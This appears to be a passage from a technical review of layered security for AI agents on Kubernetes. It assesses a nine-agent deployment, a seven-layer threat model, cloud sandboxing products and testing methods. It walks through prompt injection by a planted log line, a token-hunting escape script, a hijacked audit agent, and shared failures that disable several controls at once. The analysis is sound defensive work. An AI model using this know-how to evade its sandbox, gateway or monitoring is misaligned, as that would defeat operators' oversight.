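Alerts still leave a delay while a person investigates. Kata Containers calls auditing "a post-mortem activity", so Ant Group's software blocks some actions as they happen, such as running known malicious programs or changing critical system files. The paper warns that a wrong decision to block can cause downtime. If the software wrongly blocked SpreadsheetAnalyst's executor, usually one script would fail, and the agent could run it again in a new sandbox. Blocking an agent halfway through repairing the checkout service could leave the repair unfinished, so an operator may prefer to alert an engineer first.

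## What combined deployments and evaluations show

Defence in depth means using several controls to prevent the same harm, so that the harm happens only if all of them fail. It works only if the controls don't fail for the same reason.

Suppose each of three controls misses one attack in 100. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same attack about once in a million. But if one administrator password can switch off all three, and the attacker has it in one attack out of 1,000, the combined failure rate is about one in 1,000. That is a thousand times worse, and tightening the individual controls hardly improves it. These calculations also treat attacks as random, but someone who finds a way past a gateway can use it every time.

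Counting a deployment's controls can give a misleading picture of its security. In Agent Sandbox's guide for Microsoft's Kubernetes service, a network policy lets only the router connect to the sandboxes. The guide's demonstration gives that router a public address and turns off its authentication, so anyone who finds the address can reach the sandboxes through it, even though the network policy works as written. The guide warns against doing this outside a demonstration.

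### Nine agents at a healthcare company

Maiti's nine agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and used Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service. They could run shell commands, install software and edit their own instruction files. Maiti designed four layers to contain them:

1. gVisor separates each agent from the node's kernel.
2. A sidecar holds the API keys and adds them to the agent's requests.
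3. Network rules limit each type of agent to a list of destinations.
4. A "prompt integrity framework" attaches trusted information about the sender to each message, and labels outside content as untrusted.

The fourth layer relies on the model following instructions, and Maiti calls it the most brittle.

In his abstract, Maiti describes the architecture as "developed and deployed", but the fleet ran on Google Cloud virtual machines without the first three layers. Those belong to a Kubernetes design that he calls the "current migration target". The machines themselves went through three stages of hardening:

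| | 3 February 2026 | 16 February | 9 March | Kubernetes target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | None | Blocks everything except remote login | Also logs outgoing traffic | NetworkPolicy |
| API keys | In shell settings | In files only their owner can read | Same | In a sidecar |
| Outgoing connections | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | DNS filtering | A list for each pod |
| Isolation | None | None | Several user accounts | gVisor |
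| Prompt integrity | None | None | Rules in the agents' instructions | Full framework |

These before-and-after measures show which controls Maiti lists at each stage, but not how many attacks were tried or how many succeeded. He describes a 90-day deployment, but the dates he gives, from the first machine image to the fleet audit on 11 March, span only 36 days.

The audit is the most informative part. An AI agent scanned all nine machines for exposed credentials and inconsistent settings, and reported four high-severity findings:

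- One agent's shell settings contained 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Bedrock.
- Any program on that agent's machine could read the configuration file that held all its stored credentials.
- A second agent's configuration file had the same fault.
- A third agent's shell settings contained a Bedrock key.

The other six machines had nothing above low severity. Automated procedures removed the keys and corrected the file permissions the same day, but several medium-severity findings about scattered credential files remained unresolved. The procedures also saved backups of the edited shell settings, which could still contain the keys. Maiti doesn't mention replacing the keys, and deleting them would not stop anyone who had already copied one from using it.

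Maiti lists protected credential files as part of the standard machine image from 16 February. The audit found exposed keys more than three weeks later, so some machines lacked this control, perhaps because nobody had rebuilt the older ones from the new image. An operator could have discovered this only by checking the machines.

Maiti's overhead figures for gVisor are better read as estimates than as measurements from this deployment. The fleet wasn't running gVisor, and he doesn't describe the hardware, the workload or how he measured the overheads.

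Maiti's account of coverage is also inconsistent. He compares his design with the eleven case studies from Shapira and colleagues' test of live agents. He claims coverage of all eleven in the abstract and direct mitigation of nine in the main text, but his table supports only eight. Of the other three, one is outside the design's scope, one is only partly covered, and one describes agents helping each other, which needs no defence. Only three of the eight are covered by more than one layer, and two are covered only by the prompt framework. The layers mostly stop different attacks rather than backing each other up. Maiti doesn't report replaying the attacks against the finished design.

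The network rules also can't force the agent to go through the sidecar, because a NetworkPolicy applies to a whole pod. The agent can connect directly to any destination that the sidecar may use. It would not have the company's key, but it would avoid the sidecar's limits on size and frequency. The published destination lists include Anthropic's own service but not Bedrock, so the company would have to change either the lists or its model provider before using them.

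Maiti led security at the company and had founded a security firm, so he was assessing his own design and had an interest in its success. That makes his claims about coverage less persuasive. His report of exposed keys is more believable, because it reflects badly on the deployment.

### Ten threats and seven layers

Podala Narasimha's design has more layers and no deployment behind it. He matches his ten classes of threat to seven technical layers: identity, permissions (RBAC and admission policies), execution isolation, network limits, the agent gateway, protection of data and secrets, and detection. Governance, which covers approvals and budgets, applies across all of them. The ratings are his own judgement:

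| Threat | Main defences | Supporting defences |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Permissions, gateway, data, governance | Identity, network, detection |
| Tool misuse | Permissions, gateway, governance | Detection |
| Confused deputy | Identity, permissions | Gateway, detection |
| Tool supply chain | Gateway | Permissions, isolation, network, detection, governance |
| Untrusted code and escape | Isolation, detection | Identity, network |
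| Exfiltration | Network, data | Identity, gateway, detection |
| Memory poisoning | Data | Identity, isolation, gateway, governance |
| Runaway action | Gateway, detection, governance | Permissions |
| Spoofing between agents | Gateway | Network |
| Untraceable action | Identity, gateway, governance | Detection |

Every threat in the table has at least two layers against it. But the gateway is one of those layers for nine of the ten threats and the only main defence against two, so a single flaw in it would weaken protection against almost all of them. This is a practical concern because developers have already had to fix flaws in agent gateways.

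Podala Narasimha tests the table by working through four attacks on paper. In one, a planted log line tells the agent to scale the checkout service to zero:

1. The reader passes its summary of the log to the planner as quoted data.
2. If the planner still asks for zero copies, the gateway's policy refuses.
3. If someone has misconfigured the gateway, the admission policy rejects the change at the API server.
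4. The series of refusals raises an alert.

He concludes that the attack has to defeat three independent enforcement points. But the quoting depends on the model, and the admission policy as printed does not cover requests from tool servers. Until an operator extends the policy to those requests, the gateway may be the only firm barrier.

Another walkthrough follows a hostile script that looks for a service account token and then attacks the kernel. The sandbox contains no token, and Tetragon kills any process that tries to open the token's path. gVisor or Kata puts a second kernel between the script and the host kernel. The script also has no network access, so it can't download more code or send out what it finds.

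The table lists isolation and detection as the two main defences against untrusted code, but the second kernel may hide the script from Tetragon. Tetragon's rule may also match no pods. It selects pods with the label `agent-sandbox`, but the published manifest puts that label on the Sandbox object and not in its pod template, so the rule works only if the controller copies the label to the pod.

The other three defences are a better example of defence in depth. A flaw in gVisor doesn't help an attacker find a token that isn't there, and a flaw in the network plugin doesn't give an attacker access to the kernel.

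Podala Narasimha lists five risks that remain with every layer in place. A permitted action may be unwise, a hijacked agent may mislead people without exceeding its permissions, and data may leave through the model provider. The isolation runtime or policy engine may have a flaw. Finally, the policies may become inconsistent, and each added layer brings more policies to keep consistent. His autonomy table and gateway policy already conflict on restarts in development namespaces.

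### What Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply

An operator doesn't have to build all of these layers, because the large cloud providers include some in their Kubernetes services: Amazon's EKS, Microsoft's AKS and Google's GKE. Podala Narasimha compared the three in October 2026 and called sandboxing the largest gap between them. Parts of his comparison were incomplete at the time, and Amazon has since changed another part. An updated version looks like this:

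| | EKS | AKS | GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed isolation | Nitro Sandboxes (microVMs) | Kata microVMs, as a preview feature | gVisor or Kata microVMs |
| Agent Sandbox controller | The operator installs it | The operator installs it | Google offers a managed version |
| Egress rules by domain | Built in on Auto Mode, otherwise Cilium or a proxy | Paid add-on that uses Cilium | Built in, with Google's newer network plugin |
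| Cloud identity for pods | EKS Pod Identity or IAM Roles for Service Accounts | Microsoft Entra Workload ID | Workload Identity Federation |

**Sandboxing.** In May, InfoQ (2026) reported an architect's observation that GKE had the only native agent sandbox of the three. Podala Narasimha likewise found no managed option on EKS. In November, Amazon launched Nitro Sandboxes, which give a pod its own virtual machine and kernel. This machine runs alongside the pod's node instead of inside it, which avoids nested virtualisation (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). Amazon charges nothing extra for the sandboxes and says they run at close to the speed of an ordinary machine. In a "confidential" mode, the sandbox also protects the workload from the host's administrators, and the operator can require proof of what is running before releasing secrets to it.

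According to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026), an operator turns on Nitro Sandboxes with one `runtimeClassName` field. Amazon's documentation lists several limits: no direct access to GPUs, at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and half the compute on machines where two threads share a core. A node with 16 virtual processors could therefore hold at most 80 sandboxes, even if they were all idle.

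Google Cloud has a similar cost. To reduce leaks between programs, it stops threads from sharing a core by default on Intel machines that run gVisor, but it still charges for every virtual processor. Google's current documentation also lists microVMs, which Podala Narasimha's table omits. On AKS, Kata requires Microsoft's own Linux distribution on the nodes, and the operator must first register a preview feature, according to Agent Sandbox's guide.

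**Egress by domain name.** Podala Narasimha writes that Amazon's own network plugin can't apply rules to domain names. AWS had announced such rules ten months earlier in *Amazon EKS introduces enhanced network security policies* (2025), but only for nodes launched through Auto Mode, in which Amazon manages the machines. A rule can name one domain or, according to AWS's user guide, a pattern that matches several.

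Until November, this forced operators to choose between layers. AWS's combined design, *Agent Sandbox on EKS*, supports gVisor with Cilium on standard clusters. On Auto Mode, it uses the built-in domain rules, but gVisor isn't available. Nitro Sandboxes may remove the conflict, since Vaughan-Nichols mentions Auto Mode fees among their costs, which suggests they can run there. Operators should still test that the domain rules apply to a pod inside a Nitro Sandbox.

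**Identity.** According to Podala Narasimha, all three services link a Kubernetes service account to a cloud identity without a permanent key. They differ in where the operator declares that link, and so which team controls it. He wants the platform team to control it, because an agent that can edit service accounts in its own namespace might otherwise widen its cloud permissions. On EKS, AWS offers session policies, which narrow a pod's cloud permissions without a separate role for each pod.

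### What anyone has measured

Podala Narasimha reports no attack success rates, delays or costs. He proposes four experiments to supply them:

1. Adapt AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with injection attacks, to a Kubernetes cluster. Researchers would plant instructions in logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then count successful attacks and completed tasks with no controls, with prompt defences only, with each layer alone and with everything on.
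2. For each enforcement point, switch off the layers above it and check that it still prevents the harm.
3. Measure the delay from the gateway and policy engine, the time to obtain a sandbox with and without a warm pool, and the slowdown under gVisor and Kata.
4. Count and time the approvals that each incident requires.

The second experiment tests depth most directly. If every attack on the full system fails, nobody knows whether five layers worked or one did.

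Attacking only the full system would also take too many attempts. In Uchibeke's prize contest, none of 879 attempts got past a restrictive policy. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, or roughly one in 290 for 879 attempts. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts. Showing a rate below one in 100 for each of three layers would take about 300 failed attempts per layer. Multiplying those three rates to get one in a million is valid only if the layers fail independently, so testers also have to look for shared causes of failure.

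Uchibeke's contest and Kenney and colleagues' 16 probes of a credential vault each measured one layer. Bindschaedler and colleagues came closer to the proposed method, because they tested their tamper-evident log with and without its added protections. But those protections all apply to the log, so the test doesn't measure how a sandbox, a gateway and a network policy perform together.

AWS includes a small test of its combined design. The sandbox has to install a Python package, call a model on Bedrock and run code, and its connections to a forbidden domain and a forbidden IP address have to fail. The blocked domain appears in the DNS proxy's log and the blocked address in the network plugin's traffic log, so an operator who watches only the traffic log would miss the blocked domain.

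The test doesn't check whether code can escape from gVisor or misuse a credential. The sandbox that runs the model's code also appears to hold the cloud identity used to call Bedrock. A malicious script might therefore be able to call Bedrock at the operator's expense, and all five checks would still pass.

### Failures that defeat several layers at once

Whoever controls the Kubernetes API server can undo RBAC rules, admission policies, runtime classes and network policies, because all of them are objects behind that server. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI makes this a realistic threat.

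To keep some protection after such a failure, an operator needs controls that the cluster's administrators can't change, such as a firewall in the cloud network, limits in the cloud's identity service and logs in a separate account. Podala Narasimha's procedure for stopping an agent has the same weakness, because it scales the agent to zero and applies a quarantine policy through the API server. A second procedure that shuts down the nodes through the cloud provider would still work if an attacker controlled the API server.

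**Shared administrator credentials.** Maiti's audit agent can log in to all nine machines and configure audit logging, although it can't alter or delete the main log of its own actions. Someone who hijacked it could undo the hardening on all of them. Maiti suggests replacing the agent with an ordinary scanning program, or giving the scanning and repair functions separate permissions. Separating the permissions seems the better minimum, since finding an exposed key doesn't require permission to change a machine.

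Podala Narasimha recommends a single policy repository for all clouds. This makes the rules more consistent, but anyone with control of one account that can approve changes there could weaken the gateway, the admission policies and the monitoring together. Requiring different people to approve changes to different layers would reduce the risk but slow updates.

A mistake in a SandboxTemplate can weaken every sandbox made from it, because this one file sets the runtime, the token setting and the network rules. If an administrator copies an old template that names no runtime and leaves network policy `Unmanaged`, every sandbox made from the copy could start as an ordinary container with unrestricted network access. An attacker would then not need to defeat gVisor or the network plugin.

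Controls outside the template can catch both mistakes. An admission policy that requires gVisor rejects the sandbox, and a default-deny network policy for the whole namespace blocks its traffic whatever labels it has. But these policies may have the same gap as the template if the same person wrote them from the same mistaken assumptions. Before releasing a template, an operator can start one sandbox from it, check which kernel is running, look for a token and try a forbidden connection.
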